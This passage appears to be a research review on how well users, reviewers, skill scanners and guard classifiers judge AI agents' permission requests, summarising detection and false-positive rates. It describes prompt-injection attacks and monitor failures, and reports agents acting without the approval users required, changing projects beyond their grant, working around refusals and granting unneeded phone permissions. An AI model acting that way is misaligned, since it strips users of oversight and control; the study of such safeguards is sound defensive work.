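An approval prompt can prevent harm only if the person answering it notices the request, understands what it would allow and makes the right choice. Studies often treat success at one of these steps as evidence of success at the others, but a user can do one well and another badly. For example, a user may fully understand a request to text the phone's location to a number, but approve it because the attacker's number looks like a friend's. Users may also block a harmless command because it looks alarming. A prompt can't stop a stalker who is holding the victim's phone, because the stalker can approve the request.

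Researchers can score users like any other detector, counting each request they block as flagged. Few studies have measured both users' detection rate and their false-positive rate.

### Android users at installation and in context

Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether users notice and understand the permissions that Android then listed during app installation in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (2012). They surveyed 308 Android users online, and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allow.

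If five in six users never look at the permission list, it can affect at most one installation in six, however clear its wording. The researchers did not test whether the people who looked were better at avoiding malicious apps. They did find a minority who noticed the warnings and understood them reasonably well, and who may protect others, for example by complaining in an app's reviews.

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) asked people about individual uses of a permission instead of the permission list. For a week, 36 people used phones with a modified version of Android that recorded when apps used protected data and functions, producing 27 million data points. Afterwards, the researchers showed them screenshots from moments when an app had used a permission and asked whether they would have blocked it. At least 80% would have blocked at least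 one request, and overall the participants wanted to block more than a third of requests.

The study's participants had already accepted the apps' permissions, but that did not mean they agreed to every later use. This fits Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. However, the study measured what people wanted, not whether they could recognise harm. Blocking a request in the interview also had no consequences, while blocking it on a phone may stop the app from working.

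### What agents ask their users

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. They also tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

Most of the 21 proposals are meant to spare the user from making decisions. Six let the user describe the rules in ordinary language, five predict the rules from the user's request or other context, and one predicts them from the user's earlier choices. Others offer a fixed choice, such as "always", "once" or "never", or have the user fill in structured rules. One accepts rules written as program code. Only three rely on the user to judge actions while the agent works.

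The commercial agents rely heavily on that last method. Four of the five asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, was the exception. It offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission.

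Users are not always prompted for approval, even when they have chosen a setting that requires it. The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool. A user who has chosen "Needs approval" and sees no prompt will reasonably assume that nothing has happened.

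Users may also struggle to withdraw a permission. Once someone had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, they could not revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it and the user could reopen them. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later. Two others learn from the user's decisions but provide no way to undo what they have learned.

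These products change quickly, and the researchers could see only their outward behaviour. But their findings show that the user's judgment is only one part of the safeguard, because users are never asked about some actions.

### Approval rates and a planted command

Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. The company attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

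A high approval rate does not prove that users are making mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 permission prompts concern a harmful action. A perfect judge would approve the other 9,900, or 99%. Users who approve 97% reject 300 prompts, which could include anywhere from none to all of the 100 harmful actions. A rejection does not prove good judgment either, since a user may prefer another way of doing the job.

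Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This shows that users don't accept everything the agent shows them. It is weaker evidence that they read individual commands carelessly, because a plan contains far more choices that a user might reasonably dislike than a command to run the tests does.

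The company also measured detection directly in an experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

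This is much stronger evidence of poor judgment than the approval rate, although the true rate in real work could be higher, because the testers were not protecting their own code and had little to lose by clicking "approve". The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but it could also arise because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic published the result while announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. It did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

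Many users avoid judging permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% have either run Claude Code with its prompts switched off or told it not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. The people who still see prompts may therefore be more careful than users in general, or may not have got around to changing the setting.

### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

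Players who know that they are looking for threats do better. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock. The results cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, in four categories:

| Category | Example | Threats that players approved |
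|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Add a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contact an unknown service | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task | Open the file that holds cloud access keys | 35.0% |

The headline is based on a mean accuracy of 66.3%, which scalex.dev equates with missing one threat in three. However, the article never defines accuracy. If accuracy covers all decisions, blocking a safe command also lowers it, so 66.3% would not be the share of threats that players caught.

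The category figures suggest a miss rate below one in three. If players had met the four categories equally often, they would have missed about 26% of the threats. The overall rate could reach 34% only if the two categories that players caught most often made up no more than about 12% of the threats. The one-in-three figure may still be right, because an average over players can differ from an average over decisions. The rates for each category are safer to use because their meaning is clear.

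The game differs from real work in ways that push the results in opposite directions. Time pressure probably caused mistakes, but players knew that some commands were dangerous, and about one in three was, so they had good reason to look closely. Players also chose to take part, and the game attracted attention on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so they probably knew more about shell commands than most people who use agents. One person could also account for several plays.

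Anthropic's testers missed 86% of their dangerous commands, far more than players missed in any category. The two groups saw different commands, so their results are not directly comparable. But much of the gap may have arisen because the players expected threats and were looking for them, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task, as ordinary users are.

Players most often missed the threat in "npm run analyze", approving the command 64.7% of the time. It runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's history, just above the prompt. Across three commands of this kind, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent out data or ran outside code. Players either did not read the information on the screen or did not connect it with the command.

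Players also blocked many safe commands. They denied 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which a program can recreate, and 59% of requests to download packages from an internal company server. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Some players seem to have judged commands by how dangerous they looked, so they caught the crudest attacks but also blocked routine deletions.

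### What software practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The practitioners were describing their own behavior, and people may overestimate how careful they are. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The interviews are most useful for explaining why attention drops. One participant complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.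 A third described approving code without reading it when a deadline was three hours away.

Users' attention also depends on the request. About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Two-thirds were less likely to approve an action that did not fit the task. In effect, these users compare the permission with its purpose, as SkillScope and MetaPermit do automatically.

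Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This is a sensible way to avoid losing files, but it can mislead people when the danger is a stolen secret. In the browser game, players were worst at catching commands that read something beyond the task, such as a file of access keys. About 62% of the practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but to keep to that rule they would have to recognise from a prompt that a file is sensitive.

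Some of the harm practitioners described happened after they had granted permission. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and the agent changed other projects as well. After another practitioner refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to rule out an entire approach as well as a single action.

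### Predicting what users will choose

If users have settled preferences, software could learn them and ask less often. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* with 205 people recruited online. Participants read short scenarios in areas such as health, finance and entertainment, in which a future personal assistant needed some of their data to carry out a request, and decided what the assistant could share. Each person's choices were fairly consistent within a given context and often resembled other people's.

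A model that predicts a person's next permission choice combines two methods. In the first, a language model is given some of the person's earlier decisions as examples. The second uses the choices of similar people, as shops do to recommend products. The combined model matched participants' choices 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no record of a person's decisions, and a history of just one to four requests improved it by 10.8%. When the model predicted only the choices it was most confident about, accuracy reached 94.4%.

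The researchers report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2% alongside the 85.1% accuracy. If all three figures come from the same set of choices, about 70% of the choices must have been of one kind. Always guessing that answer would then have been right about 70% of the time, which makes the 85.1% less impressive. The model clearly does better than such guessing when it knows something about the person, but perhaps not when it doesn't.

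A prediction counts as correct if it matches the user's choice, whether or not that choice was safe. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access. A model trained on their choices will repeat those mistakes and be scored as correct. Likewise, a model trained on the choices of someone stalking their partner would learn to share the partner's location. For Claude Code users, a program that approved every command would predict their decisions with 97% accuracy without stopping any commands.

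People's reasons for clicking also affect what the model learns. Wu's participants considered hypothetical scenarios, while a deployed system would learn from people at work. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat them as a lasting preference.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also avoid hurried decisions by setting rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them.

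The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action.
- In another, a language model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions, and 44 people decided on the other ten, including all seven that went too far.
- In the last group, 35 people first wrote a rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

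All three groups saw the same plain descriptions, which included the data, recipient or amount involved. The table shows how often participants approved each excessive action when prompted about it.

| Excessive action | Decided every action | Model decided some first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
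| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than the group helped by a model, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all of the necessary actions.

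Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most excessive actions still produced a prompt. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, participants approved 133 at the prompt, and "allow" rules let the other 15 run automatically. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked both excessive actions without affecting any necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know in advance what a "never" rule would block, and keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

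The approval rates need careful interpretation because people who wrote "never" for an action saw no prompt for it, which leaves more permissive people in the last column. But the difference remains when the actions settled by rules are included. Of all excessive actions, 60% went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action.

Yan cannot say why writing rules made people more lenient. Perhaps they felt that the rules had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control did not show that they were well protected. Recruitment is a possible weakness, since Yan assigned all the later participants to the group with rules. The difference was similar among the participants who were originally randomized, but only 16 of them had written rules.

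An excessive action in this study was one that the task did not require, and it was not always harmful. Many travellers would welcome a call to confirm the flight, for example. But participants also approved actions that they had rejected in questions about the assistant before the simulated day began. The rule-writers later received prompts for 56 excessive actions that they had said it should never take, and they approved 24. This is a problem for software that predicts permissions from stated preferences, because the same person may decide differently when an agent is waiting for an answer.

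### When the agent itself misleads the user

A permission prompt is even less useful if the user relies on a compromised agent to explain what is happening. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people who worked with such an agent on realistic tasks. Only 8.6% perceived the attack, and 2.7% correctly identified it.

Three-quarters of the participants felt able to perceive risks from AI, but this confidence did little to protect them. Technical experts were more vulnerable than others in some scenarios, and Li and colleagues suggest that this was because they paid attention to how the agent worked and overlooked what it produced. People who habitually questioned what they saw had a 39.5% higher rate of perceiving attacks, but the overall rate was so low that most of them must still have missed the attack.

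These figures describe how often people noticed a deceptive agent, not how well they answered approval prompts. A prompt that the agent doesn't control could draw attention to an action that the conversation conceals. It would have to show the actual action, though, because a compromised agent's summary could repeat the deception.

### What helps people decide

Context seems to help when people consider it. Wijesekera's participants could identify uses of a permission that they objected to once they saw the situation. But displaying more information is not always enough. In the browser game, most players approved a suspicious script that was visible above the prompt. Among the practitioners, 42% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

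A permission prompt should include the fact the decision depends on, such as what a script will do or whether a recipient is new. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that warnings should interrupt the user and be easy to verify. They also found that warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because people assumed that a system that issues warnings was checking for danger, so adding more warnings could make users less careful.

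Showing people fewer prompts can save their attention for the decisions that matter, but the evidence for this comes mainly from long sessions. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 prompts, and practitioners describe the same fatigue. In Yan's short test, however, fewer prompts did not improve decisions. People who decided every action answered 18 prompts, while those helped by a model answered ten, seven of them about excessive actions. The group helped by a model approved excessive actions slightly more often than the other group, even though such actions made up a much larger share of what they saw.

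Software that remembers a user's answers can ask less often, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Consent Outlives Context* that approvals given for harmless tasks can later let harmful actions run without a new prompt. Remembering narrower approvals would reduce this risk. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient alone and keep asking about new ones. Nobody in the study tested this, but it would address the main fault of the four broad rules, which is that most of them covered both wanted and unwanted actions.

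Describing consequences in plain words should help people who don't know what a tool's technical name means. Yan's study cannot show how much these descriptions help, because every group saw them. People in the study who decided every action still approved 35% of the requests to read their private messages, so the descriptions are not enough on their own.

Somebody also has to translate a tool's declaration into those words. Yan built a program in which a language model sorts tools by consequence, using only their names, descriptions and expected arguments. On 120 tools that people had labelled, a "never" rule based on the model's answers would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the others. When the program instead asked the user about uncertain cases, 11% still passed without review and unnecessary interventions rose to 7%. These were ordinary tools, not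 written to deceive. A malicious author could write a description that led the model to the wrong label, and the user would then see a clear but false explanation.

Prompts could also show users whether they can undo an action. The practitioners treated a deletion they could reverse from a backup very differently from a permanent change to the system. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing the recovery options in the prompt and reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Neither idea suits every kind of harm, because a user cannot take back a location that a stranger has already read.

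## How well reviewers, scanners and automated approval systems judge

Claude Code users approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, which is one reason to have a trained reviewer or a program decide instead. A reviewer or scanner can examine a tool before anyone installs it, and an automated approval system can check each tool call as the agent works.

### Human reviewers

In October 2018, Google announced that an app in its Play store could request permission to read text messages and call logs only if the user had chosen it as the default app for texts or calls, or if Google approved an exception. Developers had to state why they needed the access, and in early 2019 Google began removing apps whose developers had not done so.

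Google's reviewers considered whether users would understand why the app needed access, how much the feature benefited them, and how central the permission was to the app. They also weighed the risk of giving every app of that kind the same access, and whether a narrower alternative existed. In effect, they compared the permission with the app's purpose, as the earlier tools WHYPER and CHABADA were designed to do automatically.

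Google later reported that the number of apps with access to this data had fallen by 98%. That is a large reduction in exposure, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because it doesn't show how many of the apps had misused their access or how many harmless features developers had to remove.

Directories of agent skills vary in how much they check the skills they list. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. ClawHub reviews the skills that developers upload and hosts them itself. SkillsDirectory moderates submissions and scans them with fixed rules, but links to code stored elsewhere. Skills.sh doesn't require authors to log in, and lists a skill once somebody has installed it with the site's command-line tool. The paper does not measure how accurate the reviews at ClawHub and SkillsDirectory are.

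Reviewers seem to agree more often on a verdict than on the reasons for it. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of phone agents, three safety experts judged 24 permission requests. Pairs of experts agreed 95.8% of the time on whether an agent should allow a request, but only 75.0% of the time on how necessary the permission was. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.87 for the verdicts and 0.57 for necessity. The experts disagreed on only one verdict, which concerned a contacts app that asked for access to the phone while the agent was only looking somebody up. All three experts specialise in the safety of such agents, so ordinary users might agree less.

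### Scanners for skills

Skill directories also run automatic scanners, and the share of skills they flag depends heavily on the scanner. Holzbauer's team collected the directories' own scan results in early 2026 and added two scanners, one from Cisco and one that they built on the language model GPT-5.3:

| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw scanner | 41.9% | not used |
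| GPT-5.3 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Cisco | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |

These rates come from partly different sets of skills, but five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), and all five flagged only 33.

This disagreement limits how accurate the five can be as a group, whatever the truth about each skill. If one scanner flags a skill and four pass it, at least one verdict is wrong. If two flag it and three pass it, at least two are wrong. Adding up these minimum errors gives:

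| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Fewest possible wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,709 | 0 |
| 1 | 6,032 | 6,032 |
| 2 | 1,629 | 3,258 |
| 3 | 540 | 1,080 |
| 4 | 168 | 168 |
| 5 | 33 | 0 |
| Total | 27,111 | 10,538 |

At most 92.2% of the scanners' 135,555 verdicts were correct. The share would be that high only if the malicious skills were exactly the 741 that most of the scanners flagged. In that case, a scanner that never flagged anything would have been correct 97.3% of the time.

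If each of the five scanners missed at most 5% of the malicious skills, all five would have flagged at least 75% of them. All five flagged only 33 skills, so the collection could contain at most 44 malicious ones. At most 220 of the scanners' 11,747 flags, or about 2%, could then be correct. If instead all 8,402 flagged skills were malicious, the average scanner would have caught only 28% of them. One of the five could still be good, but their disagreement doesn't show which.

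Liu and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of the skills in their larger collection were malicious. At that rate, about 43 skills here would be malicious, which fits the first case, although the true rate in their collection may be higher.

#### Adding the surrounding project

A skill that reads access keys looks less suspicious inside a project for managing a cloud account. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore took skills that both the Cisco scanner and GPT-5.3 had flagged, and had a language model compare each one with its surrounding documentation and code. Of 2,887 cases, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check cost about one US cent per skill.

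The 0.52% is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and the rest weren't necessarily false alarms. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects and judged all of them benign, but even if 15% of such projects were malicious, a sample of 18 would contain none about 5% of the time. An attacker can also write convincing documentation, or change a skill's contents after it has been checked. For example, 121 listed skills pointed to seven abandoned projects whose addresses an attacker could have taken over.

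#### Scanners tested on labelled skills

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small model to score a skill from its SKILL.md file and used labelled examples to compare it with other detectors. They ran two tests, one in which the malicious skills came from attack families absent from the training data and one in which all the skills came from unfamiliar sources.

| Detector | New attack families: detection rate / false-positive rate | New sources: detection rate / false-positive rate |
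|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, a pattern-matching scanner | 10.5% / 0.7% | 1.3% / 1.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.1% / 0.7% | 42.8% / 0.9% |
| SkillScreen | 95.6% / 3.3% | 97.3% / 36.0% |

SkillScreen detected new attacks well but wrongly flagged many harmless skills of a kind it had not been trained on. One source contained harmless and malicious skills that differed only in their commands, such as one that reports free disk space and one that deletes files. SkillScreen flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless skills.

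To catch 99% of malicious skills in the test with new attack families, SkillScreen would have to flag 23% of harmless skills, and the prompted language models would have to flag 87% to 100%. Those models gave only a few dozen distinct scores, so a small change in the cut-off could flag many more harmless skills. At the ordinary cut-off, only about 4% of SkillScreen's flags would be correct if 0.16% of skills were malicious.

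Researchers have also evaded skill scanners in tests, as Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports.

### Claude Code's automatic mode

Automatic mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a classifier. The alternatives were to keep prompting the user, to switch the prompts off, or to run the agent in a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring. In automatic mode, an action passes through these checks:

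1. Claude Code applies the user's own permission rules. Anthropic makes an exception for very broad rules that allow actions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules in practice allowed any command.
2. If the rules don't settle the matter, a fast filter judges the action. It is deliberately quick to object.
3. If the filter objects, a slower check reasons about the action and decides whether to block it.

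The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode sees neither the agent's reasoning nor the results of its tool calls. Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) says that hiding the reasoning prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, and *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* explains that hiding the results keeps malicious text in a file or web page away from the classifier. A separate probe scans the results for injected instructions before the agent processes them.

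BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* summarizes the company's own tests of the full process. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests from inside Anthropic. It missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. (Doolpa attributes the 0.4% to the fast filter alone, which is less plausible for a filter designed to object too often.)

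The classifier appears far better than the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, who missed 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts, although it judged different actions. Its 17% miss rate is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false-positive rate is low enough for daily work. If one action in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 83% of those, only about one block in six would be correct, but a wrong block would usually cause only a short delay.

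A harder test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios in which a user asks for routine maintenance, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. The requests were deliberately varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Of the 253 actions Claude Code attempted, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that it should have blocked (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that it should have allowed (19.8%).

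Only 160 of the actions reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached it, so a better classifier could not have stopped them. The classifier allowed the other 64. A language model labelled the actions and people verified its labels, but whether a vague request authorises a particular deletion is partly a matter of opinion. Anthropic's 52 cases and these scenarios may also differ greatly in difficulty.

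### Guard models on individual tool calls

A guard model is a language model that judges another model's proposed actions. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested several guard models on records of agents at work. For each tool call, the guard model received the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, and judged whether the call was safe.

The researchers report that most guards do well when the user is malicious and worse when the harm comes from injected text or a harmful tool. They rely mainly on F1 scores. The false-positive rates below follow from their published accuracy figures and case counts. Each cell gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate:

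| Guard model | Malicious user requests | Injected text and harmful tools | Injected text, ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 85% / 31% | 8% / 3% | 2% / 1% |
| ShieldAgent | 96% / 91% | 52% / 37% | 97% / 54% |
| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard fit the researchers' description. They were built to recognise harmful text, which a malicious request contains but a transfer to the wrong account may not. Qwen3Guard caught almost none of the unsafe calls in the last column.

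GPT-4o and ShieldAgent scored well on malicious requests largely because they flagged nearly everything, including most of the safe calls. Unsafe calls made up 72% of that test, so a guard that flagged every call would have scored an F1 of 83.6%, compared with 84.8% for GPT-4o and 82.6% for ShieldAgent. In the last column, they caught nearly every unsafe call but also flagged more than half of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the injected text in the history, which seems to make a guard more likely to flag whatever the agent does next.

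The team trained TS-Guard to judge whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and whether the call is safe. It did well in the middle column partly because some of its training data came from other subject areas of the same benchmark, so the last column is a fairer test.

A guard's explanations can help an agent resist attacks and complete legitimate tasks. In one attack test with a small open-weight agent, 86.5% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only TS-Guard's safety rating, and 7.0% when it also received the explanation. The agent completed 52% of its legitimate tasks with the rating alone and 58% with both. MetaPermit's explanations of blocked calls had a similar benefit.

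#### AUC by type of task

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran a broader comparison of 23 models as judges. Each rated the risk of 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals from the AgentDojo benchmark. The judges saw only the written instruction, without a tool call or any history. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Ray also gives separate results for five small and medium-sized models:

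| Area | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The banking and Slack rows are the closest available to separate results for payments and messages, but the samples are far too small to rank the areas. Slack has only five attacker goals, so each one determines a fifth of the AUC. Even for all 132 instructions together, Gemma's AUC of 0.81 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.91.

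A model with a respectable AUC can still block many ordinary tasks. When Ray set Gemma's cut-off so that it missed only about 1% of the attackers' goals, Gemma blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

Ray then had judges screen a working agent's tool calls, with 949 runs per setup. The strictest judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of tool calls and lowered the share of completed tasks from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the workspace tasks, where no attack had succeeded without a judge, completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. With a more lenient judge, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks still succeeded, down from 45, a reduction that could be due to chance.

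Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. In a repeat of 389 runs, the strict judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was in place. The lenient judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place. So a guard's score on recorded calls can't fully predict its effect on a live agent.

### Signals of outside influence

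Some guards look for calls influenced by outside text. A program can estimate this influence by removing each source of text in turn and measuring how much less likely the agent's call becomes. If removing a web page lowers the likelihood of a payment more than removing the user's request does, the payment may come from an injected instruction.

Agents often need outside information to do what the user asked. A user may ask an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number, so the agent looks it up. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 such cases in *Influence Is Not Authority*. In each, they kept the authorised action the same and changed only whether the user or a legitimate tool supplied a necessary value.

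Moving the value to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models, by an average of 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma. Changing the action to an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, shifted the score by a further 0.53 and 0.46 points. On average, the harmless lookup therefore shifted the score about twice as much as the attack did. With the cut-off set to avoid every false alarm, the score caught only 25% of unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

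Ahad and colleagues also tested two complete guards. One of them, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to reason about the influential text. When that text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions, authorised and unauthorised, so a legitimate payment would have failed if a web page contradicted the user's request for it.

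AttriGuard compares the agent's call with a reference call made while the outside text has less control. Matching calls pass automatically, and others can go to a further review. The review blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls it examined and 66% of the authorised ones. But 57.5% of all unauthorised calls matched the reference and so avoided review, compared with 29.2% of authorised calls. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36% of unauthorised calls and 47% of authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

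AttriGuard did better in a live test on 14 tasks with contradictory outside text. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 2 of 70 runs with the guard and 17 of 70 without it. The guard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user wanted. It also blocked nine authorised calls, and the agent did not recover from any of those blocks.

### Phone agents that press "Allow"

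An agent that operates a phone's screen can answer the phone's permission requests itself. The user then has no say, even though the phone displays a normal approval prompt. *"Allow" to Achieve* tested four models on 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps. A permission request appeared at the third step of each task. Some requests were necessary, such as notifications for an alarm, while others were unnecessary, such as a clock app asking for the microphone so that the user could stop alarms by voice.

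The researchers ran every task again with a reminder to ask whether the current task required the permission. The arrows show the change:

| Model | Necessary permissions granted | Unnecessary permissions granted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% → 94.0% | 69.2% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 95.5% → 92.6% | 56.1% → 18.2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% → 68.2% | 26.8% → 15.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% → 34.9% | 25.6% → 2.6% |

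The reminder helped Gemini and Qwen considerably, but it made GPT-5 refuse most of the necessary permissions too. Under a stricter set of instructions, the models granted almost no unnecessary permissions, but they granted only 16% to 53% of the necessary ones.

The researchers suggest that the agents press "Allow" to clear an obstacle and finish the task. The experiment can't establish the agents' reasons, but it does show that irrelevant details affected their choices. In one comparison, a calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists. GPT-5 never granted this odd request during a music task but granted it in 7 of 14 calendar tasks, even though the calendar task didn't make sharing playlists any more necessary.

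### Whether judges decide better when they see more

The judges work with very different information:

| Judge | Permission or tool | Details of the action | User's request | Earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play reviewer | Yes | No | No, only the app's purpose | No |
| Skill scanner | Inferred from the skill's files | No | No | No |
| Claude Code's classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not tool results |
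| TS-Guard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with tool results |
| Phone agent | Yes | The requesting app and its reason | Yes | Yes |

Real judges can do worse with more information, although an ideal judge never would. The phone agents saw the task, the permission and the reason for it, and still granted permissions that the task didn't need. With access to source code, ToolGuardian's rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two benign ones.

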